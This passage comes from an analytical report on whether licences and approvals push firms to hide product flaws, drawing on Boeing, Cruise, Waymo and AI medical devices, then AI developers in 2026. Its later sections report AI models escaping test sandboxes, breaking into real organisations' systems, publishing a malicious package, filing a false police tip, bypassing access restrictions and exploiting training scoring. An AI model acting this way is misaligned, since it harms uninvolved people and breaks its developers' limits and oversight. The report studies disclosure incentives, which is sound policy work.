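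Sentinel's main weakness is that it relies largely on insurance claims, which record diagnoses and prescriptions but often leave out smoking, weight and medicines bought without a prescription. It is also much less useful for devices, because claims usually don't identify the model of an implant. Registries can fill that gap because they record which implant each patient received and whether it had to be removed. Australia's joint registry began reporting in 2007 that an artificial hip made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, was failing unusually often. DePuy recalled it worldwide in August 2010.

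Outside data makes exposure more likely, which in the earlier illustration encouraged disclosure however much the approval was worth. But it helps only with harms that have already reached patients, so nobody could have found Magellan's 2013 laboratory tests in an insurance database.

### Why regulators rarely take the approval away

A fixed fine does little to deter a firm with a very valuable approval, so in theory the best threat is to revoke it.

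Regulators seldom carry out this threat because patients may need the product, as very sick infants needed Zolgensma. They also make exceptions for factories whose drugs patients may need. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that since 2013 the FDA had let more than 20 foreign factories keep sending certain drugs to the United States after banning their other products, often because it feared shortages. The exemptions covered more than 150 drugs or ingredients.

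Prosecutors face a similar problem, because a drug company convicted of health care fraud generally can't sell to Medicare or Medicaid, the two largest public insurance programmes. When Pfizer settled a case in 2009 over illegal promotion of its painkiller Bextra, the guilty plea came from a subsidiary that, according to CNN, had never sold a pill, so Pfizer itself could go on selling to both.

Firms can see this pattern, so the threat of revocation probably deters them less than its severity suggests. The threat is least credible for a product with no substitute, whose approval may also be the most valuable. A narrower threat can be more believable. A regulator can stop reviewing a firm's other applications, as the FDA did with those that relied on data from one of Ranbaxy's factories, or a court can block new sales while existing users keep their machines, as happened with Philips.

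### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing withheld important facts about the 737 MAX from the FAA despite aviation's reporting programmes. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without time in a simulator. This made the plane cheaper to adopt and helped it compete with the Airbus A320neo. Southwest had ordered 150 of the planes in 2011, and Boeing had agreed to cut its price by $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Boeing therefore stood to lose a favourable condition of the approval, not the approval itself.

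The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down on its own. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then in 2016 extended it to low speeds and gave it more power. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. That group knew only about the original version, although the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change. Neither the group's 2017 training report nor the manuals airlines gave pilots mentioned MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

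Boeing also kept quiet about a flaw it found after approval. In 2017 its engineers discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAX aircraft. The company decided this wasn't a safety problem and planned to fix it in 2020. It told the FAA only after a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018. A faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly in that crash and in another in Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

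The voluntary programmes were meant for people who operate aircraft, not for the company that designs them. Pilots couldn't report problems with software they had never heard of. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, but their written report left out important symptoms and the plane flew again the next morning. After the crash, some American pilots complained to NASA about the MAX, including how little information the manual contained.

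Some Boeing employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. These employees could see a flaw early, but they had much more to fear from reporting it than a pilot would from reporting that he had flown at the wrong altitude.

Regulators did eventually withdraw permission for the MAX to fly. They grounded it worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, compared with a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Regulators acted because two planes had crashed, not to punish dishonesty. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, and the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

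### What the successful rules have in common

Under NASA's reporting system, the Danish law and the chemical amnesty, people knew in advance what penalty they would face if they reported, and it was low. But silence was still risky: a pilot who files no report can have his licence suspended if the FAA finds the violation, and the EPA threatened full penalties for any study that firms didn't submit. Southwest's case shows how leniency fails when the regulator doesn't insist on a repair.

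The people who came forward also had little to lose commercially. An airline can still sell tickets after a pilot reports flying at the wrong altitude, and most of the old chemical studies did not lead to a product being withdrawn. No firm used these programmes to report a flaw that could destroy its main source of income. Boeing had far more at stake, and few people outside the company knew enough to expose a flaw.

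Evidence from outside the firm has exposed flaws of that kind more reliably. DePuy could dispute the Australian registry's figures on its hip implant, but it couldn't stop surgeons from reading them. This evidence usually comes only after the product has hurt people, so regulators also need ways to reach the engineers and testers who see a flaw first, and to protect them from their employer.

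## What have firms with permits for AI products done?

Some AI products, including robotaxis in California and software that helps doctors make diagnoses, already need a permit that a regulator can suspend. The best-documented case is Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM). In October 2023 one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street. Cruise left the dragging out of its first accounts to several regulators, and California suspended its permits three weeks after the incident.

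### What the permit was worth

A robotaxi firm in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The CPUC requires an active DMV permit, so a firm that loses that permit can't use its CPUC permit.

Until August 2023, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only in parts of San Francisco and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) let it charge throughout the city at any hour. City agencies had objected. Callers to 911 had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in the last seven months of 2022, most of them by Cruise's, and the city complained that one Cruise car had run over a fire hose. CPUC staff decided these were not proper grounds for a protest.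 Waymo, Cruise's strongest rival, received similar permission the same day, so the permit didn't protect Cruise from its competition.

Mathews (2024) reported in a history of the crash and its aftermath that GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise over eight years. A former employee told her that Cruise was aiming for revenue of $150 million a year by the end of 2023. GM's chief executive hoped for $50 billion a year by 2030, according to Fortune (2023). Most of the permit's value therefore lay in future growth, which required more cars, more cities and the goodwill of regulators. The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on October 3, the morning after the crash, to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco.

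### The crash and the briefings

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and didn't detect her underneath. The car then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

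Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the CPUC. It shows how early the company knew about the dragging:

- **3:45 a.m. on October 3:** An engineering director told colleagues in a chat channel with 77 members that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath.
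- **6:00 a.m.:** More than 100 employees attended a crisis meeting that discussed the dragging.
- **6:28 a.m.:** Staff received a link to the full 45-second video, which showed it.
- **6:45 a.m.:** Senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the company's public statement.

The employees who briefed officials that day planned to play the video and wait for questions. The table shows what happened. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, also regulates Cruise's vehicles.

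| Agency | What Cruise did on October 3 | When the agency learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Showed a video that failed before the dragging, didn't mention it, then sent the full video | That afternoon or soon after, from the video |
| DMV | Didn't mention the dragging; the two sides dispute whether the video showed it | Later, from another government agency |
| CPUC | Telephoned without mentioning the dragging; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | By October 19, when Cruise sent the video |
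| City transport, police and fire departments | Played the full video several times and confirmed what it showed | During the meeting |

City officials noticed the car's second movement as soon as they saw a clear video. A Cruise employee who was also watching it for the first time compared it to a "jolt of lightning". The DMV's officials would therefore probably have noticed the dragging if they had seen the whole video clearly, although some Cruise employees thought the officials had looked away in shock.

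Cruise left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, an omission that poor internet connections can't explain. NHTSA required these reports to describe events before, during and after a crash. The first was due within a day, and the ten-day report repeated its account. A paralegal prepared both and said he hadn't known about the dragging when he wrote the first. But company policy required a deputy general counsel to approve that report, and notes from a meeting earlier that morning record her view that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on November 3, after GM urged it to.

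### Was Cruise protecting its permit?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Much of the evidence supports that conclusion. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within three hours of their meeting and showed it to the city's transport agency, which Cruise's staff regarded as an adversary. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have had little reason to show it to agencies that might tell the DMV. Cruise's chief legal officer said he didn't know about the dragging when he went into the DMV meeting.

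The evidence of deliberate omission is stronger for what Cruise told the press. Executives were determined to correct early news stories that blamed Cruise for the whole accident and didn't mention the Nissan. But communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, hours after senior members of their team knew this was false. Their chief wrote that Cruise had no obligation to share anything with the press. The aims of managing the press and protecting the permit overlapped somewhat, since Cruise was trying to expand in a city whose officials opposed it.

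Some of Cruise's behaviour towards regulators looks less innocent. After the DMV meeting, two senior employees were relieved that officials hadn't noticed the dragging, and one reportedly said something like "we dodged a bullet". Employees knew the video had failed during the NHTSA meeting and expected questions about the missing part, but nobody called either agency to explain it. On October 10, the DMV asked for a full video. Cruise waited three days, then showed a longer version that left out the camera angles with the clearest view of the dragging. Cruise said it had been trying to follow the DMV's detailed request, and it uploaded the original video later that day.

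Quinn Emanuel's conclusion also has limits. Smith (2024), a law scholar, pointed out that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The investigators did not interview any regulators.

Federal prosecutors reached a harsher settlement with Cruise in November 2024. The company accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may accept such a charge partly to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't prove what any particular employee intended, but it is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding.

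NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled a separate civil case in September 2024, suggests that Cruise had filed other incomplete reports. The company reviewed its earlier crash reports and added details to four of them. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, so this looks more like a habit of leaving out details than a plan to hide serious accidents.

Confusion and press management seem to explain the first omissions better than a plan to protect the permit does. The wish to expand more plausibly explains why employees who knew that regulators might have missed the dragging later said nothing. Even then, silence was a poor way to protect the permit, because several agencies could compare what they had seen. The chance of exposure was so high that a company that had calculated carefully would have disclosed the dragging.

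### What the omission cost

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because its cars were unsafe around pedestrians and because it had failed to disclose the dragging. None of the five drug and device makers discussed earlier lost an approval for hiding something, but Cruise lost its permission to operate at least partly for that reason.

We can't tell whether Cruise would have kept its permit if it had reported honestly. The DMV could have suspended the permit on safety grounds alone. But an honest report might have led instead to a short pause and a software recall. Cruise developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still after the crash, and as late as October 16 a DMV official said the agency wanted to finish dealing with the accident before considering Cruise's expansion.

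The fines were tiny by comparison:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 |
| NHTSA civil penalty | $1.5 million |
| CPUC penalty | $112,500 |
| Settlement with the injured woman, as reported by Mathews | $8 million to $12 million |

The CPUC's penalty was the legal maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. Together, the three government penalties came to about 0.02% of what GM had invested.

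Losing the permit did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, recalled the software in 950 vehicles, dropped its plans for a dozen cities and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and that it expected this to cut spending by more than $1 billion a year. Its stated reasons were growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM didn't mention the suspension, but losing more than a year while Waymo expanded must have made the business less attractive.

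### Crash reports from Tesla and others

Cruise reported to NHTSA under a 2021 standing order that requires named firms to report certain crashes. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's, that steer and brake while a human remains responsible. These systems don't need a federal permit. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards. In 2026, for example, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's certification of its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, only after Tesla had put it into commercial service in Austin, Texas.

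In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, 2025). For most of these crashes, the order required a report within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch and others gradually. It blamed the delays on a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. In September, NHTSA asked the company for more information (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

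Late reports on medical devices often arrived in batches too. If Tesla's systems failed to process data sent by its cars, the company could have had evidence of a crash that no employee knew about. But the audit is weak evidence about permits, because a carmaker with no permit to protect can also report late. Tesla has another reason to avoid reports, since NHTSA uses them in its investigations. When NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 into traffic violations by Tesla cars using driver assistance, it listed crash reports filed under the order as evidence.

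The public sees less of a crash report than NHTSA does, because firms can ask the agency to keep the written description confidential. In 2025 Tesla routinely did so, while Waymo usually let the agency publish its descriptions. Tesla's redactions don't violate the order, but they stop outsiders from judging whether the software or another driver caused a crash.

NHTSA relaxed the order, effective June 2025. Firms now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. The longer deadline gives firms more time to establish the facts, but it wouldn't have solved the problem at Cruise, because its leaders knew about the dragging before the company filed its first report. The change also makes later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

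California has added a source of information that firms don't control. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the firm must send the notice to the DMV.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's filings with NHTSA show a firm that repeatedly recalled its software and kept its permits. The table covers its first four recalls.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault |
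|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a towed pickup truck, which two cars hit within minutes |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses |

A recall costs Waymo little because it can fix the fault with a software update and keep its cars in service, but a pacemaker maker may have to pay for thousands of operations. For this reason alone, we would expect Waymo to disclose flaws more readily than a pacemaker maker, regardless of how much it values its permits.

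Cheap software updates also let a firm correct a fault long before it announces a recall. Waymo had updated its software to deal with gates and chains by November 2024, six months after NHTSA began investigating and six months before the recall. The updated cars had no known fault during the delay, but the public learned about the original fault late.

Outsiders exposed Waymo cars' failure to stop for school buses. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Austin's school district then used cameras on its buses to document about 20 violations, including several after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo filed the recall only after the district published this evidence.

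In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day and soon published its own account, which included an estimate that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Waymo disclosed the crash much faster and more fully than Cruise had disclosed its own, though its account also presented the crash favourably. Waymo may have learned from Cruise's suspension. But Waymo's crashes happen in public, often in front of cameras, so its response to them doesn't show how it would treat a flaw that only its engineers could see.

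### AI medical devices

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, mostly software for reading scans. Nearly all reached the market through 510(k) clearance, often without a clinical trial.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 of these devices. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning tests of their performance with patients or patient data.

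Early recalls might mean that makers are selling unfinished products, or that they find and report faults quickly. Timing also partly explains them, because many AI devices were so new that any recall had to be early. The study found more recalls among devices without clinical validation, but this could reflect differences in device type as well as the lack of testing. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Pressure from investors to launch early could explain this, but so could larger sales and better systems for handling complaints.

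Adverse event reports are less informative than recalls. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found fewer than a thousand reports in the FDA's MAUDE device database for AI devices the agency cleared from 2010 to 2023. The great majority concerned a handful of products. They argue that the reporting forms suit devices that break, but not software that becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients or scanners differ from those in the software's training data.

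Even a careful reader of reports to the FDA often can't tell whether AI contributed to an event. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI and that 148 (34%) contained too little information to decide. *More than algorithms* (2023), by Lyell, Wang and colleagues, analysed 266 events and found that 82% involved problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Mistakes in using the device made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm.

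The most serious errors may never be reported. Suppose a program designed to find 90% of lung tumours misses one, and the radiologist misses it too. When the tumour is found a year later, the hospital may blame the radiologist or nobody. The maker may decide that the program worked as intended, because the FDA cleared it with a known error rate. If the program started finding only 80% of tumours, that would be a serious flaw, but no single missed tumour would reveal it.

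None of these studies compares what makers of AI devices knew with what they told the FDA, or separates late reports on AI devices from late reports on other devices. Researchers could start with makers' records of software updates. If a maker corrected a drop in accuracy without reporting it, those records would show that its engineers knew about the problem and when they fixed it.

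## Would an AI licence give developers a reason to hide flaws?

In the United States, developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), need no permit like those for robotaxis, or any other permission, to release a new model. But in June 2026 the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks, and several proposals would give it clearer powers to intervene. An AI licence would go further, because a developer would need it to train or release an advanced model and could later lose it.

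### The law in December 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers that take part have no duty to report flaws after release, and officials can't use the order to make the scheme a mandatory licence. But the order does create new institutions, and the law firm Ropes & Gray's alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing such models before release.

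Ten days later, the Commerce Department removed two models from the market by another route, export controls. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations on June 9. On June 12 the department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic concluded that it had to disable the models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

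A developer can lose its right to sell a model even where it never needed a licence. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after the US government ordered export controls. Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of its kind. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, and called the problem narrow. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

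California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that would do the same. The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Could a report cost the developer its right to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
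| California, since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Yes, the Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model |
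| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Commerce Department | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if people are in imminent danger | Yes, through an emergency order |

The bill would require large developers to register every year, but they would not need official approval to release a model, as they would under a licence like the FDA's. The Secretary of Commerce could, however, suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a danger that a single incident, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a renewable final order 90 days. A developer that ignored an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and managers who deliberately ignored one could go to prison for up to ten years. The government could no longer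 use other powers, such as export controls, to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk.

The bill would also override state rules on incident reporting, including those in California and New York. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including outside evaluators working inside the leading companies and a government power to block risky training, which would come close to a licence.

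### Few incidents are reportable

Drug makers have to report even suspected harm, but the AI laws set a much higher threshold. In California, developers have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

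The FRONTIER Act would drop the requirement that somebody be hurt. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer would have to decide, for example, whether a model that broke into another company's computers during a test was out of control or following badly written instructions. Medical device manufacturers make similar judgements about injuries.

Under the bill, the 72-hour deadline would run from when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. A developer that never searched its records might never reach that point.

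### What developers disclosed in 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results.

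Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. In one case Claude extracted login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

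More incidents came out over the next three months:

| Incident | Who made it public | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude broke into three organisations' systems | Anthropic | July 30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the test | August 4 |
| OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki | Outside researchers | September 4 |
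| Claude broke into a fourth organisation's systems | Anthropic | September 9 |
| Claude sent police a false tip about a murder | Anthropic | October 9 |

Anthropic acted quickly once it had found the first three break-ins. It identified them by July 24, contacted the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. But the earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent to find relevant records, missed a fourth break-in from January. The company discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

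Most of the delay therefore came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incidents. These reports would have counted as prompt under a rule that measures delay from when the developer finds out, even though the January break-in went undiscovered for seven months.

The false tip also took a long time to come to light. On July 18, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and wrote that it might have information about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports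 that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The police called what they described as a two-month delay "unacceptable". The delay includes the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to report it, and only the time taken to report it could be a sign of reluctance to disclose.

The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some cases involved websites run by federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it didn't publicly name the organisations. It said some had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems.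 Anthropic also judged that the incidents had minimal effects, but outsiders can't easily check this without the names.

OpenAI's record was also mixed. It had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in itself. A day earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had described how the company paused internal access to a model after failures that had not shown up in its tests. But OpenAI had not told the public about the wiki posts. A group led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged the episode and promised to publish rules for disclosing such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later in September, it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

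Prompt disclosure can also present a flaw favourably. On July 30, Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor security, but also identified two problems with the models: they had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Merck also chose the more comfortable explanation for Vioxx at first, but Anthropic corrected its account within weeks, before finishing its investigation.

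### What these cases can predict

The 2026 incidents show that developers sometimes disclose embarrassing failures that nobody else has noticed. Californian law probably didn't require reports of any of the incidents in the table, since none is known to have killed or injured anyone. Anthropic also disclosed the break-ins only a month after the government lifted its ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it knew that officials could stop its sales.

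But the reports put little revenue at risk. The break-ins happened while Anthropic was testing models without the safeguards it adds before general release, and the company said those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Anthropic could admit what had happened without withdrawing a product. A developer with a licence might have much more to lose, especially if it had to report that a model already on sale was dangerous and its safeguards didn't work.

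OpenAI's announcement also made it easier for Anthropic to disclose, because a company that admits a problem after a rival has done so stands out less. It reduced the benefit of staying silent too. Outsiders now realised that developers' records might contain break-ins, so they would be more suspicious of a company that acted as if it had nothing to report.

The sample is very small, mostly concerns two companies and omits any incident that a developer successfully kept quiet. It is still fairly good evidence that outsiders find some incidents and that developers can overlook others in their own records for months.

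### Applying the rule to an AI licence

Under the rule set out earlier, a firm hides a flaw if p(cV + F) < dV + R. Here V would be the value of the licence and p the chance that a hidden flaw is exposed. The developer would lose a share c of the licence's value if the flaw were exposed, and a share d if it reported the flaw itself. F is the fine and R the cost of fixing the flaw.

In the earlier example (with d = 0.1, p = 0.2 and c = 0.3), a firm with a $10 billion approval would disclose only if the fine were at least $2.1 billion. The FRONTIER Act's fine for failing to report is up to $1 million a day. A developer with a $10 billion licence would have to hide a flaw for almost six years to owe $2.1 billion, and by then the model would be long out of date.

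The June export controls suggest how large d might be. If a model earns its money over about six months before a better one replaces it, an 18-day ban would cost roughly a tenth of its value, or d = 0.1. If competition is close, the cost could be higher, because customers who switched to a rival might not come back. The German broadcaster DW called the ban a potential major setback for Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, though the sale went ahead in November.

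However, a developer can often fix a released model without withdrawing it. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. If a new jailbreak gets past a classifier, the company can update the classifier without changing the model. If the regulator let sales continue during the update, both d and R could be close to zero, and the developer would have little reason to hide the jailbreak. Waymo similarly corrects its robotaxis with software updates.

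Flaws that come from training cost more to fix. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after the model learned to exploit the way the company scored its work. In April, the company stopped changing its main training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system that produced them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. A month's delay could make R very large for a developer whose rivals release a new model every few months, though it would be a minor expense for most manufacturers. Anthropic had no licence at stake when it accepted the delay and later described it publicly.

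The chance of exposure, p, would vary widely between flaws. Anyone can test a released model for jailbreaks, and many researchers do. AISI ran a hacking test 43 times and found that Mythos 5 had exceeded its limits in 9 of the runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. Outside researchers found their evidence in the wiki's edit history. But outsiders would have struggled to discover another problem that Anthropic disclosed in August. In some training runs, the company had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which might teach a model to disguise what it is thinking. Only employees could see this, and there were no victims to complain.

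Frequent new models would raise c if each one needed a licence. Like drug firms, AI developers would need the regulator's trust for their next product, but within months. If exposure made the regulator delay the developer's next, equally valuable model by 60 days, a third of its six-month life, c would rise from 0.3 to about 0.63, and pc from 0.06 to nearly 0.13. Since pc would then exceed d, the developer would disclose.

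A regulator could undo this incentive by also delaying the developer's next model after an honest report. In the same calculation, a 30-day delay would raise d from 0.1 to about 0.27, and the developer would go back to hiding the flaw. A licence would therefore encourage honesty only if developers expected the regulator to treat those who reported a flaw much better than those who hid one.

The rule suggests that a licence would do least to encourage developers to report flaws that arise in training, take weeks to fix and cannot be detected from outside. Developers would have much less reason to hide a jailbreak that they could patch quickly and that outside researchers would probably find anyway.

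### What exactly would the regulator approve?

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works well for medicines because several conditions hold, and they doubt that all of them hold for advanced AI. One condition is that the regulator knows what it is approving. A pill taken years later contains the same molecule that the firm tested, but an AI developer may retrain its model, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards many times after release.

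This makes it harder to say what counts as a post-approval flaw. Suppose a developer discovers that its licensed model gives useful advice on making a weapon, and replaces the model with a corrected version the next month. It could argue that the approved product no longer exists, so there is nothing to report. The regulator would never learn that the model had been dangerous for months, or that a rival's model might have the same flaw.

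If every change needed a new approval, a developer might put off a safety fix to avoid the review. It could also describe an important change as minor, as Guidant did with its defibrillator. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report only after a "substantial modification", such as adding a major feature or releasing the weights, and it leaves the criteria to the Commerce Department. Its emergency orders avoid the problem because, unless the order said otherwise, a suspension would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

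The regulator also has to know which harms to test for. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators know most of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have good statistics on them. With advanced AI, developers and regulators may not even know what the possible harms are. OpenAI paused its long-running model because of failures its tests had not covered. A licence based on known dangers could therefore provide little assurance about new ones, and the regulator would depend even more on reports after release.

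Drug regulators also know when a test is taking place, because firms must register their trials and work with hospitals and outside statisticians. But an AI developer can run thousands of tests in private and abandon any that produce awkward results. It can also use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

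Carpenter and Ezell raise two other difficulties: AI risks may spread beyond a model's users, and several organisations share responsibility for a model. The break-ins illustrate both. The 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package belonged to people who weren't taking part in the test. Irregular ran the environment where the tests went wrong, but the bill would require only the developer to report.

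The industry's structure is more favourable to licensing. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best when a regulator has a manageable number of firms to watch, and only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. The bill's strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But if a developer has published a model's weights, withdrawing the licence won't recover copies people have already downloaded.

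### The cases for and against a licence

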